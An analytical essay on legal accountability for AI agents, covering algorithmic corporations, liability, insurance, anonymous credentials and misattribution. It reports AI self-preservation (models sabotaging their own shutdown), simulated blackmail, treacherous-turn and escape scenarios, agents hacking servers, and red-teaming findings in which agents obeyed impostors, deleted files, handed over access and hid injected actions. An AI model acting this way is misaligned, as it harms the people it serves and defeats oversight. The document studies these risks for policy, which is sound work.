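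There is a little evidence on how models regard their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested whether models would sabotage their own shutdown. Models that already resisted did so more often when Palisade told them in the prompt that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But the prompt also made the shutdown sound permanent, which might have increased resistance even in a model with no concern for its copies.

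### How an algorithmic corporation would work

Nobody can reliably read an agent's goals from its code. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose a legal structure that would give agents a reason to sort themselves into groups with shared goals. They call it an *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, and it would work as follows:

1. One or more humans set up the company and own it. A register records who they are and gives the company a unique number, and a change of owner takes effect only when the register records it.
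2. The company can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name.
3. An AI manager receives the company's master key, a secret digital key that lets it spend the company's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits.
4. The manager issues limited tokens to other agents. One agent might be able to read network settings without changing them, while another can approve purchases up to $100. Banks and shops check each token against the register.
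5. Anything an agent does with the key or a valid token counts as the company's own act. An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp can't, because the law recognises no separate actor inside it.
6. A victim sues the A-corp and collects from its assets. The owners normally lose no more than they invested.

The tokens are much like delegation certificates, except that a penalty takes money and computing power that the agents themselves were using. In the home-network story, investigators would need to find the A-corp whose token authorised the connection, but they wouldn't have to decide whether its eighteen copies were one actor or many.

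Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require agents to use A-corps for any significant public activity, and require businesses to check the agents' credentials. Leaving this to the market wouldn't protect a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, who never chose to deal with the agent. It also wouldn't help when both sides of a deal prefer anonymity, as in the sale of illegal goods.

They are less clear about who could see the owners' names. They describe A-corps as publicly tying agents to known humans, but they also compare the system to a credit card, where the shop learns that the card is valid and the bank names the holder only under legal process. The credit card model would give owners more privacy, but a victim might need a court order to identify them.

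### Would these companies develop coherent goals?

Whatever an agent is trying to do, it needs resources, above all computing power. Arbel and colleagues argue that this gives an A-corp's manager a strong reason to be careful with the master key. If the manager hands full control to an agent with other goals, that agent can spend everything, and the manager has no legal way to get the money back.

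In one hypothetical example, one copy of Claude wants to book its user a flight to Istanbul and another wants to book one to Copenhagen. The Istanbul copy holds the key, and it might let the other copy research cars to the airport, then book one, and give it wider permissions only as trust grows. Agents with quite different goals could still do limited jobs in return for some of the company's computing power, much as a stock clerk needn't share the founders' vision.

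If a manager misjudges another agent, the company could end up with two agents that have full control and conflicting goals. They would race to spend its money until it could no longer pay for the computers they run on. The A-corps that survived this selection would tend to be the ones that pursue a coherent set of goals. Such a company should also avoid breaking the law, because paying damages would leave it with less to spend on those goals.

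Some steps in this argument have much better support than others:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Agents sometimes pursue goals that nobody intended | Experiments, including simulations in which models attempted blackmail |
| Agents need computing power and other resources | Plainly true, though an agent might use its owner's resources or steal some |
| Agents avoid acts that would cost them resources | A general argument and the online simulation |
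| Managers share control only with agents that have similar goals | A comparison with company founders |
| A-corps with conflicting goals run out of money | A comparison with competition between ordinary firms |
| The survivors obey the law | An argument that works only if victims can trace the harm and collect |

The last three steps are predictions about companies that don't exist yet. The last is the most doubtful, because selection favours companies that keep their money, including those that cause harm without getting caught. If victims traced only a quarter of the harm, an A-corp would save money by skipping the human checks, like the company in the running example. Competition would then favour the careless A-corp, however coherent its goals were.

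### Whether agents would value the company's money

The agent that hacked a server to book a class was trying to get a place before the class filled up. A lawsuit over the leaked data might reach its A-corp months later, after the agent had finished its task and stopped running, so the agent would have had nothing to lose.

Arbel and colleagues expect the manager to prevent this, because it outlasts the agents it hires and would pay for their mistakes. That is plausible for a manager with a long-term goal, such as keeping a warehouse stocked for years, but a manager whose only goal is to satisfy today's request has much less reason to protect next year's budget.

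Another problem is that the money belongs to the human owners, who can take it out as dividends and close the company. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that owners of a successful A-corp might choose to pay its agents a kind of salary by letting them spend some of its assets on the agents' own goals. Without something like this, a fine would take money that a misaligned agent could never have used for its own purposes. But many owners would be reluctant to fund goals they didn't choose and might not understand.

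### How limited liability could weaken the penalty

The A-corp is meant to connect harm to a human who can be held responsible, but limited liability caps what that human can lose. Suppose the company in the running example moves its agent into an A-corp with $50,000 in assets. If the agent causes $1,000,000 of damage, the client can collect only $50,000. The human checks would reduce the A-corp's expected payout from $5,000 a year to $1,000, so the company wouldn't spend $30,000 on them. Even if victims traced every harm, the A-corp would need more than $375,000 in assets for the checks to be worth buying.

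The company would have bought those checks if it had run the agent itself and borne full liability. An A-corp could therefore make an operator less careful than it would be under the ordinary rules.

Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can "pierce the veil", making owners pay personally, when a company has too little capital, when its owners mix its money with their own, or when it is a cover for fraud. They add that owners remain liable for wrongs they order and for their own negligence. Skipping the human checks looks negligent, so the client might be able to sue the parent company directly.

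These replies help, but they make the outcome hard to predict. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a case Arbel and colleagues cite, a man divided his taxi business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this alone didn't make him personally liable. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, told Straight Arrow News (*States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*) that a parent company's liability would depend partly on whether the AI's activities were within the parent's expectations. That could be a serious gap, since A-corps are meant to handle acts that no human expected.

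Arbel and colleagues chose limited liability partly to encourage people to use A-corps. They would accept wider or even unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it. The case for encouraging people also becomes much weaker if the law eventually makes A-corps compulsory, as they propose.

### Deposits, insurance and suspension

Some penalties on agents wouldn't need a new kind of company. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) proposes that agents put down a cryptocurrency deposit when they accept work and lose it if they fail. A *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it under set conditions, would enforce this.

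A deposit can deter an agent even when it is much smaller than the harm. Suppose a forbidden shortcut would save an agent $2,000 in computing power and the agent has a one-in-four chance of getting caught. If it cares only about the money, the risk of losing a deposit of more than $8,000 outweighs the saving. But $8,000 would cover less than 1% of a client's $1,000,000 loss. And if the owner provides the deposit and would otherwise get it back, losing it is mainly a penalty on the owner.

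Smart contracts also can't easily detect failures outside the blockchain. A program might be able to check whether an agent completed a calculation, but it would struggle to detect whether the agent wrongly deleted a client's records. Xu treats this as an unsolved problem.

Under Xu's scheme, agents without money could stake their reputation, and a bad record would count against them later. This looks like a weak penalty, because Xu would let agents issue their own identities, so an agent that had lost its reputation could start again under a new name. Friedman and Resnick analysed this practice, known as whitewashing.

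Compulsory insurance would do more for victims. In Xu's version, the premium depends on an agent's reputation, safety certificates and past performance. The insurer pays the victim, then tries to recover the payment from whoever was responsible or from the agent's deposit. Insurance could also restore the incentive that limited liability removes. If an insurer covered the full $1,000,000 and charged exactly the expected loss, the premium in the running example would be $100,000 without the human checks and $20,000 with them. The owner would buy the checks even if the A-corp had only $50,000, provided the insurer could confirm that someone was doing them.

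Suspension can work even on an agent that doesn't care about penalties. Xu suggests an emergency control that would stop a dangerous agent's payments, along with rules that might let an agent buy computing power but not hire people. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a commentary on state legislation, suggests that judges could cut off lawbreaking AI systems from computing power. Both measures work only if payment firms and cloud companies enforce them and the agent can't come back under another name.

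Xu recommends starting with liability for the human sponsor and moving gradually towards insurance and deposits. Xu favours this shift partly because fully liable sponsors would keep agents under tight control. Supporters of operator liability would probably see that control as a benefit.

### Giving AI systems economic power

An agent must have money before it can lose any. Xu warns that it could use that money to pay people to do what its own safety filters block, or to bribe someone to get around a security system.

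A *treacherous turn* happens when an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue harmful goals openly. An A-corp could make this easier by letting the AI build up assets in the meantime. Arbel and colleagues give three main replies. The AI would hold those assets where courts can see and confiscate them. Having a legal way to pursue its goals would make going rogue less attractive. Other A-corps that profit from trade would also have a reason to help stop a treacherous turn.

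These are good reasons to think A-corps would restrain an AI that still depends on the legal system. They are less convincing for an AI that plans to escape its control, since it would follow the rules until confiscation was no longer a threat. The third reply also assumes that the other A-corps have different goals. If most of them ran on the same model, they might join it. Arbel and colleagues suggest that voters could require more variety in how developers train models.

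*Gradual disempowerment* is the worry that humans could lose control little by little as AI systems take over more of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that automation will produce large profits in any case, and that without A-corps these may go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, limit their size according to their record, or ban them from critical sectors.

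This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks that banning A-corps would keep wealth widely spread. But it assumes that governments will stay independent of the companies they tax, and people worry about disempowerment partly because great wealth buys political influence. AI Frontiers accepts that legal rights could help a rogue AI gather wealth and power, but notes that a powerful enough one might do so without them. It suggests narrower bans, such as on AI voting or AI access to bank accounts and the stock market. A ban on bank accounts would stop A-corps from working as planned.

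### Laws against AI personhood

In 2017, the European Parliament suggested giving some robots the legal status of "electronic persons". Since then, several US states have moved to rule out AI personhood. By September 2026, legislators in 12 states had introduced bills against it, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee had passed them, according to AI Frontiers. Tennessee's law, which the law firm Orrick dates to 23 April 2026, excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in the state's code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), published in The Regulatory Review, reports that Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March.

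Many sponsors have religious reasons, but accountability is also a common one. Cody Maynard, who introduced the Oklahoma bill, told Public Radio Tulsa that he doesn't want a company to blame a self-driving car's AI for a crash (*Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored an Ohio bill, told Fox News that he wants "the human to be liable for any misconduct" (*Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*).

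Arbel and colleagues want to penalise agents "either in addition to or instead of their principals". Maynard's objection is strong against penalising only the agent, but much weaker against penalising both, especially if owners had unlimited liability and so could not pass the bill to anyone else.

Other opponents have objections that unlimited liability wouldn't answer. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) for banning businesses run by algorithms, because he expected them to be useful mainly for crime. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, worries about what a limited status might lead to. American law traditionally reserved rights such as free speech for humans, but it develops by analogy, so existing doctrines could lead courts to recognise some form of AI personhood. The A-corp is itself based on an analogy with the ordinary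 corporation, which already has some of these rights.

Critics of the bans mostly don't claim that today's AI systems should be legal persons. AI Frontiers describes legal personhood as probably unwarranted for current language models, and The Regulatory Review objects that the laws close the question permanently while research continues. Their case for waiting is fairly strong, since the bans change little in practice. AI systems have no legal personality now, and the bans mainly stop judges from recognising it.

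The bans may not prevent A-corps. AI Frontiers notes that the four laws in force don't address whether AI systems can run a company, and the company, rather than the AI system, would be the legal person. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise companies governed partly by software, though Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human.

Ohio's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, would rule out penalising the agent itself. It would void any attempt to hold an AI liable, and would bar AI systems from owning property or managing any company. The owner or user would be responsible for harm, and so would the developer if a defect caused it. Victims could also pursue a parent company that had deliberately given an AI subsidiary too little money to pay for damages.

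## The case for letting some agents stay anonymous

Ohio's bill would make an AI agent's owner or user pay for the harm it causes, which works only if somebody can identify them. One way to ensure this is to require a name on record for every agent before it acts. Critics reply that most agents will never seriously harm anyone, and that recording a name for each would damage privacy, free speech and competition more than it would improve safety.

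### What a universal requirement would cost

Suppose a nurse suspects that her hospital overcharges patients. She has an agent compare thousands of public price lists and post the results on a forum. If the agent must carry a credential that can be traced to her, she has to trust that neither her employer nor a hacker will see the record, and she may decide not to publish. Chan and colleagues want to make it possible to link agents to people, but they accept that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and people with new ideas, and could put some people in danger. They write that identity binding "may not be appropriate in every application of agents".

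Some governments want names so they can hold people responsible, but Caragliano notes in *Real Names and Responsible Speech* that they also use real-name registration to silence dissent.

An agent's identifier can create risks even if it doesn't name the person or company behind the agent. If services log where each agent goes, anyone who steals the logs can see which agents do valuable work and which websites they rely on. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could then plant instructions on those websites to trick an agent into handing over information or money.

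Identity checks also shut out people without a passport or driver's licence, while a well-equipped fraudster may get through. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) points out that AI tools can already produce a realistic selfie of a person holding a matching licence. Small developers, and volunteers who give their agents away, would also find an identity system harder to afford than large AI companies.

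Requiring identifiers could also give too much power to whoever issues them. If shops accept only agents that a few big companies have approved, those companies can keep out their rivals' agents. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) sees independent agents as "a computational counterweight to platform domination", because they could find people better deals and avoid manipulative web pages. A platform that controlled the identifiers would have a commercial reason to refuse such agents.

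### South Korea's real-name rule

In 2007, South Korea began requiring large websites to verify people's identities before letting them post. Lee (2012), in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*, reports that the rule followed several celebrity suicides that people linked to malicious comments, and that it covered 35 websites in 2007 and 153 in 2009.

Users could still post under nicknames, and the website kept a record of who they were. The rule is therefore a fairly close precedent for proposals to keep an operator's name in a sealed record.

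Findings differ on whether the rule made comments less abusive. In *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (2012), Cho and Kim measured the share of posts containing any of 34 swear words on a large portal's political forum, where people used nicknames. The share fell from 5.16% in the 60 days before the rule to 3.71% in the 60 days after. Over the same period a year earlier, it had risen from 5.95% to 6.68%. On a newspaper's forum that already showed real names, the share barely changed.

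That is some evidence that the rule worked, but most large Korean websites already verified people when they signed up, so the rule may not have made many users easier to trace. The results for individuals are also mixed. Among people who had sworn before the rule, occasional posters were less likely to swear again than in 2006, but heavy posters were more likely to.

The regulator's own study found that malicious comments fell by just 0.9%, according to Poynter (2012). Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, found that 18.1% of comments were abusive on news websites that checked identities, compared with 11.5% on those that didn't. They examined 13,219 political comments on 26 websites during the spring 2012 election campaign, when the government had announced that it would repeal the rule and many websites had stopped enforcing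 it.

Finding more abuse on websites with identity checks doesn't show that the checks make people ruder. Only five websites still used them, and people who commented ten or more times wrote almost half of the comments there, compared with about a fifth elsewhere. Cho and Kwon still found more abuse after matching similar commenters, but the websites that kept the checks may already have had rougher discussions.

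The rule also left websites holding a lot of personal data. In July 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two services run by SK Communications, in a country of about 49 million people. The rule probably wasn't the only reason the company had those records, since Korean websites had collected national identity numbers before the rule existed. But it made it harder for websites to stop collecting them, because they had to keep a user's identity details for as long as a post stayed up and for six months after it came down.

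On 23 August 2012, the Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously struck the rule down. It gave several reasons:

- The regulator's research didn't show that defamatory or insulting posts had fallen significantly.
- Fear of punishment could stop people from posting lawful opinions.
- Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a national identity number couldn't post at all.
- Users could move to foreign websites, which didn't have to comply.
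- Someone who wanted to hide could use another person's name and number.
- Police could often trace offenders through internet addresses, and websites could remove illegal posts.

Foreign companies could easily avoid South Korea's internet identity verification rule. YouTube turned off uploads for users whose country setting was South Korea and argued that the rule therefore didn't apply to it, according to *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023), an article by the Korean digital-rights group Open Net.

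An operator could move an agent to a foreign service even more easily than a person can change websites. The Korean evidence therefore gives little support to a rule requiring names for every agent that posts comments. That evidence is less relevant to payments or hacking, because few people will sue over an insult, while a client who has lost $1,000,000 has a strong reason to use an identity record.

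### Proving that a person exists without naming them

A *personhood credential* shows that someone is a real person without showing who they are. In the design that Adler and colleagues describe, it works as follows:

1. A person shows an issuer, such as a government office, that they are real and have never had a credential from that issuer. They might use a passport or a tax number, and they have to renew the credential from time to time.
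2. When they join a website, their device sends a *zero-knowledge proof*. This is a mathematical proof that they hold a valid credential, and it doesn't reveal the credential itself.
3. They get a pseudonym that works only on that website. The website can tell whether the credential has already opened an account there, but it can't connect the pseudonym to the person's name or to their accounts elsewhere, even if it shares its records with the issuer.

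An agent could use its owner's credential to show that it acts for a real person. If Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, had demanded a credential from each owner and allowed three agents per credential, Gal Nagli couldn't have registered a million agents. If it had accepted credentials from five issuers, his limit would have risen to 15. Adler and colleagues still prefer several issuers, because a single one would have too much power over who can go online.

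A website can penalise the owner by suspending their personhood credential. The owner then can't return under a new name, as with Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. But nobody can make the owner pay damages, because the credential leaves no name to give to a court. An intermediary could provide the name if it held it under seal.

The threat of suspension deters harm more when the account is worth more. If an anonymous person runs the agent from the running example and the website notices all the damage it does, human checks cost $30,000 and cut the chance of suspension from 10% to 2%. They are worth buying only if losing the account would cost more than $375,000, and few accounts are worth that much. But if the agent only posts on a forum, and a $20 filter would cut the chance of suspension for spam by the same amount, the filter is worth buying once the account is worth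 more than $250.

Personhood credentials are therefore promising against spam, fake reviews and vote-rigging, where each act does little damage and most of the harm comes from one person running many accounts. They are poorly suited to cases where a single act does serious damage, such as an agent deleting a client's records.

A long-lasting pseudonym can also build a reputation. In 2020, the Korean portal Naver began showing each user's past comments. By June, it was deleting 63.3% fewer malicious comments than at the start of the year, according to Bu's *Negative Comments Violating Naver Regulations Decreased by 63%*. Naver credits the public histories with discouraging abuse, but it also let users block one another and upgraded its AI filter in the same months, so the effect of the histories alone is unclear.

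Suspension also has gaps. Because nobody can link a person's pseudonyms, someone banned from one forum can start again on the next with a clean record. People may also rent out their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if websites don't limit how often each credential can be used. In these farms, people would pass a website's check and then hand the account to an AI.

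### Requiring names only when the stakes are high

Another compromise is to ask for a name only before an agent does something that could cause serious harm. Suppose a student's agent that summarises public web pages has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10,000 of damage. The expected harm is $10 a year, so an identity check costing $20 a year would cost more than it could save, even before counting the loss of privacy. The same check would be cheap for the company in the running example, whose human checks would prevent $80,000 of expected harm.

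A tiered rule might look like this:

| What the agent wants to do | What it has to show | What can happen to its operator |
|---|---|---|
| Read public web pages | Nothing | The website blocks the agent or slows it down |
| Post or vote on a forum | A personhood credential | The forum suspends the credential |
| Move money | A verified bank customer | The bank freezes the account, and the victim can sue |
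| Change settings at a power station | A named company and its signed permission | The company pays damages or faces prosecution |

South Korea ended up with something similar. In 2022, its Constitutional Court voted five to four to uphold an identity requirement for message boards run by public institutions, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2013* notes that mobile phone companies kept collecting identity numbers after most websites had to stop.

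US Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would require platforms with at least 50 million US customers to admit independent agents that users choose. In return, each agent's provider would have to register it with the Federal Trade Commission, keep a record of what it does and act in the user's interests, Goodman explains. A penalty could therefore reach the provider, but the duties mainly protect the agent's own user and would do less for an outsider whom the agent harms.

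Tiered rules depend on somebody checking who operates an agent at the right moment. A bank can refuse a payment until it knows who is behind the agent. But the agent that hacked a server to book its user a class began with a harmless task, and a server's owner has no chance to ask for a name when an agent breaks in. An operator who had given a name only for payments might be impossible to find after such an attack. A partial solution is to base the requirement on what an agent can do, so that one with access to hacking tools needs a named operator from the start.

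### The reply from supporters of universal binding

Supporters of a universal requirement can argue that this last problem is a reason to name every agent's operator. General-purpose agents can do things their operators never planned, so nobody can sort the harmless ones from the dangerous ones in advance. This argument is strong when an agent has broad access to other people's systems, but much weaker for the student's agent if its software can only read web pages.

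They can also say that a rule for agents would leave people free to speak anonymously. The nurse could use an agent to study the price lists, then post the results herself under a nickname. That would protect her if the rule covered only agents that post. But if it covered every agent, the record would still connect her to the research. Being free to post without an agent would also be less help to people who come to rely on agents for most of what they do online, such as someone whose disability makes typing difficult.

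The best argument for requiring a name is that suspending a pseudonym does not compensate a client who has lost $1,000,000. A deposit would rarely cover such a loss, and an insurer would probably want to know whom it was insuring. The argument is convincing for agents that could cause that much damage.

For agents that could do only minor harm, the choice depends partly on how much a society values anonymity, which no experiment can settle. Better evidence would help with the other parts of the decision. A government could phase in a name requirement, choosing at random which services start first, and compare harm on those services with harm on the others. It would also need to check whether the harm had moved to other services and how many lawful users had left. The Korean studies couldn't make a randomized comparison because they followed a few forums or compared websites that had chosen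 whether to comply.

The effect of a registration rule would depend heavily on who evades it. If careless operators mostly register under borrowed names, investigators may trace no more harm than before, while honest operators bear the burden of complying.

Personhood credentials need a similar test of how often suspended people come back and what they pay for someone else's credential. If a replacement costs $50 and the account had no valuable reputation, suspension costs the account's owner only about $50. The forum operator would then spend at most $4 to cut the chance of suspension from 10% to 2%, so it wouldn't buy the $20 filter.

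## Stolen credentials, hijacked agents and deliberate framing

Putting a name on record for every agent helps only if investigators end up with the right name. Suppose a client in the running example loses its records, and its log shows that the command to delete them came with a valid key belonging to the company's agent. At least four stories fit that entry:

- In a theft, someone copied the agent's key and used it on another computer. The company's agent did nothing.
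- In a hijacking, an outsider hid instructions in something the agent read, such as an email, and the agent followed them. The company's own software did the damage, but the company didn't want it.
- In a framing, a rival wanted the company to take the blame and arranged the evidence to lead there. The rival might have used theft or hijacking to do it.
- In a false excuse, the company ordered the deletion and now blames a thief, a hijacker or a rival.

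A shop or database that checks the agent's certificate can't tell these cases apart, because the key may be genuine in all of them. The client has even less evidence. As *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out, people harmed by an agent see only their own interaction with it and have no direct way to connect the agent to an operator.

### The Drift thefts of 2025

Hackers have already used an AI agent's stolen credentials on a large scale. Many companies that used Drift, an AI chat agent for websites, had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their sales records. In August 2025, hackers used stolen Drift access tokens to copy data from those Salesforce accounts. Google's security researchers reported the thefts that month and estimated that they might have affected more than 700 organisations.

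The hackers needed only the tokens to get the data and didn't have to fool the chat agent. They had stolen the tokens from the systems of Drift's owner, Salesloft, so a customer could have guarded its own passwords perfectly and still lost data. The hackers also deleted traces of their searches, but Google found that Salesforce's underlying logs had survived, so customers could still investigate.

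Stolen agent credentials rarely trigger the warnings about unusual behaviour that a stolen human account would, according to Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' articles.

### Agents that obeyed the wrong people

An attacker doesn't need stolen credentials if the agent follows instructions from strangers. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested this on six agents in February 2026. The agents ran on OpenClaw, which can run any command its user could. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, an editable memory and access to a chat server. Four used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

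Each agent had an owner who was supposed to be in charge of it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. Several of the results matter for tracing harm:

- The agents did most of what strangers asked, as long as it didn't look harmful. One gave a researcher who wasn't its owner a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him.
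- An impostor took the name of an agent's owner. In a channel where the two had already talked, the agent noticed that the account behind the name was the same as before, and refused to help. In a new private conversation, it believed the impostor, deleted its memory and instruction files, and handed over administrative access.
- A researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a set of rules, kept in a document that the researcher could still edit. After the researcher added new rules, the agent tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the chat server. It also shared the document with another agent, although nobody had asked it to.
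- In a test after the two weeks, an impostor posing as the owner told an agent that a named man was dangerous and that it should warn everyone it could. The agent emailed its whole contact list.

The false warning is the most worrying of these for an investigator because it came from the agent's real account. A register of agents would have correctly led the investigator to the owner, who had nothing to do with the warning.

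The agents also resisted many attacks. They refused to follow instructions hidden in images or coded text, forge an email's sender or alter stored emails. Two of them rejected a message from a researcher who claimed to be their owner and said a thief had taken over his accounts. But they checked his story by asking the account he said the thief controlled. A real thief would have given them the same answer, so an owner who had lost his account might have been unable to stop his agent.

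Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures and didn't estimate how often they happen. They didn't record every failed attack, the software was at an early stage, and the agents had unusually broad permissions. Their study is good evidence that an agent can act for someone other than its owner, but it can't show how likely this is at a company that limits what its agents can do.

### How often planted instructions work

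A much larger test measured how often attacks succeed when they hide instructions in material the agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%.

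To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. An operator whose agent falls for such an attack may have seen nothing wrong.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the models were to a single-turn attack. Competitors could read the agent's conversation before writing their instructions, which real attackers usually can't do. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But real attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of working, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

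These figures make an operator's claim of hijacking believable. To judge whether it is likely, a court would also need to know what share of agents' harmful acts results from hijacking. That share depends on how many people attack agents and how many operators cause harm themselves, neither of which the competition measured.

### Making an innocent party a real cause

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), which proposes a system for investigating accidents that involve several agents, shows how a rival could frame someone without forging anything. A dishonest participant with a valid key arranges for harm to follow only if an innocent participant sends a routine message. When investigators rerun the events without that message, the harm disappears, because the innocent participant really was a cause, even though it did nothing wrong.

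Du and Chen propose treating causing harm and being at fault as separate questions. Under their system, every agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and a shared record reveals any later changes. Investigators find a participant at fault only if it helped cause the harm and its recorded conduct broke a duty that the participants had registered in advance. They can then rerun the events with the dishonest participant following its registered rules, which reveals who set the trap.

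Du and Chen prove that, under this system, nobody who kept to their duties can be found at fault. The proof allows for dishonest insiders, but it assumes that nobody steals a key, that agents influence one another only through recorded messages, and that investigators can rerun the events exactly.

The result also depends heavily on what the duties are. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of conduct in their test cases, the finding of fault changed in 69.8% of them.

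Asking a chatbot to read the logs and name the culprit looks like a poor substitute for Audita. In simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita blamed nobody, but language models blamed someone in every run, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "none". The comparison favors Audita because Du and Chen designed both the system and the test, and they used older open-weight models as judges.

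### What wrongful fines do to deterrence

Fining the wrong operator is unfair, and it also gives other operators less reason to be careful. Suppose a regulator fines companies $60,000 for skipping the human checks from the running example, which cost $30,000, and catches 60% of the companies that skip them. A company that skips the checks can then expect to pay $36,000 in fines on average. If careful companies are never fined, the checks save $6,000 more than they cost.

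If thefts and false trails lead the regulator to fine 20% of careful companies as well, a company that buys the checks still expects to pay $12,000 in fines. The checks then save it only $24,000, which is less than they cost, so it would do better to skip them.

If the regulator fines a share *p* of careless companies and a share *e* of careful ones, the checks are worth buying only if

60,000 × (*p* − *e*) > 30,000, or *p* − *e* > 0.5.

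False claims of hijacking also weaken a company's incentive to be careful. Suppose the regulator never fines a careful company, but a quarter of the careless companies it would have fined escape by claiming that someone hijacked their agents. That cuts *p*, the chance that a careless company is fined, from 60% to 45%.

| Careless companies that pay | Careful companies that pay | What the checks save | Does the company buy them? |
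|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | $36,000 | Yes |
| 60% | 10% | $30,000 | Indifferent |
| 60% | 20% | $24,000 | No |
| 45% | 0% | $27,000 | No |

The economist Ivan Png analysed both kinds of mistake in *Optimal Subsidies and Damages in the Presence of Judicial Error* (1986). A larger fine can make up for them. If 20% of careful companies are wrongly fined, any fine above $75,000 would make the checks worth buying. But each careful company would then expect to lose more than $15,000 to these fines, and some might stop using agents that do more good than harm.

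It also matters whether the company could have prevented the mistake. An employee who approves the agent's riskier actions might notice that it is about to follow a stranger's instructions, so holding the company responsible for hijackings can give it a reason to pay for such reviews. That employee can't stop a rival from planting false evidence on someone else's computer, so holding the company responsible for framings mostly just punishes it without making it more careful.

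### Who bears the loss under existing rules

The clearest rules on misattribution concern contracts and payments. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the US model law on electronic contracts, an order binds a person if it was that person's act. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 9* lets the other side prove this "in any manner", including by showing how well a security procedure works. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7009. Attribution and effect of electronic record and signature* also covers acts by the person's "electronic agent".

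A valid key is therefore evidence that an order was the owner's act, but it isn't conclusive. If a thief used the key to order a printer, the order wasn't the owner's act. An order from a hijacked agent is harder to classify, particularly under Arizona's wording, because it did come from the owner's electronic agent.

These two provisions don't specify who has to prove the point. A Connecticut rule on leases of goods puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the record came from the other person, according to FindLaw's *§ 42a-2A-208. Attribution*.

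In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a newer template for national laws, the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* from UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law. The model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties to a contract first follow any procedure they have agreed on for attributing an automated system's actions. If they have none, the action is attributed to the person who "uses the system for that purpose". That person can't disown the action just because the outcome was unexpected.

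This would defeat an operator who argued only that its agent had done something strange. It is less clear whether an operator still "uses" an agent for a purpose a hijacker chose. Companies could settle the question in advance by contract, and the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* offers wording for agreements about automated systems.

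Payment law protects consumers more. In the United States, a credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, and the card issuer has to prove that a disputed use was authorised. The limit for a lost or stolen debit card is also $50 if the customer reports it within two business days of finding out, but it rises to $500 after that. A customer who doesn't report unauthorised payments within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows them can lose more.

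These limits may not help someone whose own agent made the payment. Under the debit card rules, if a customer gives a card to another person, that person's payments count as authorised until the customer tells the bank otherwise. A bank could argue that giving card details to an agent is similar. The customer could reply that the money was spent by a hijacker, to whom they never gave the card. Companies also have weaker protection than consumers, since a business with ten or more employee credit cards can agree to give up the $50 limit.

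Who pays for the client's deleted records is a separate question. To win damages, the client would normally have to prove that the company's agent deleted them and that the company was legally responsible.

### Presuming that the key holder acted

Courts could make the client's case easier by presuming that whoever holds a key is responsible for what someone does with it. An older UN template, UNCITRAL's Model Law on Electronic Commerce (1996), takes this approach to messages between businesses. A recipient who properly follows a checking procedure that the sender had agreed to can generally treat the message as the sender's. This protection ends once the sender has warned the recipient that the message isn't genuine and the recipient has had reasonable time to react.

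The best reason for a presumption against the operator is that the operator can store the key safely, cancel it after a theft and keep records of what the agent did. The client can do none of these things and probably can't see the records. If the client had to prove everything, an operator could protect itself by keeping no records.

But operators can lack evidence too. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, relying on data from a faulty accounting system called Horizon. English courts presumed that computers worked properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary, and the defendants couldn't inspect the system. In 2019, a High Court judge found that Horizon's errors could create false shortfalls and that staff at its supplier, Fujitsu, could change branch accounts remotely.

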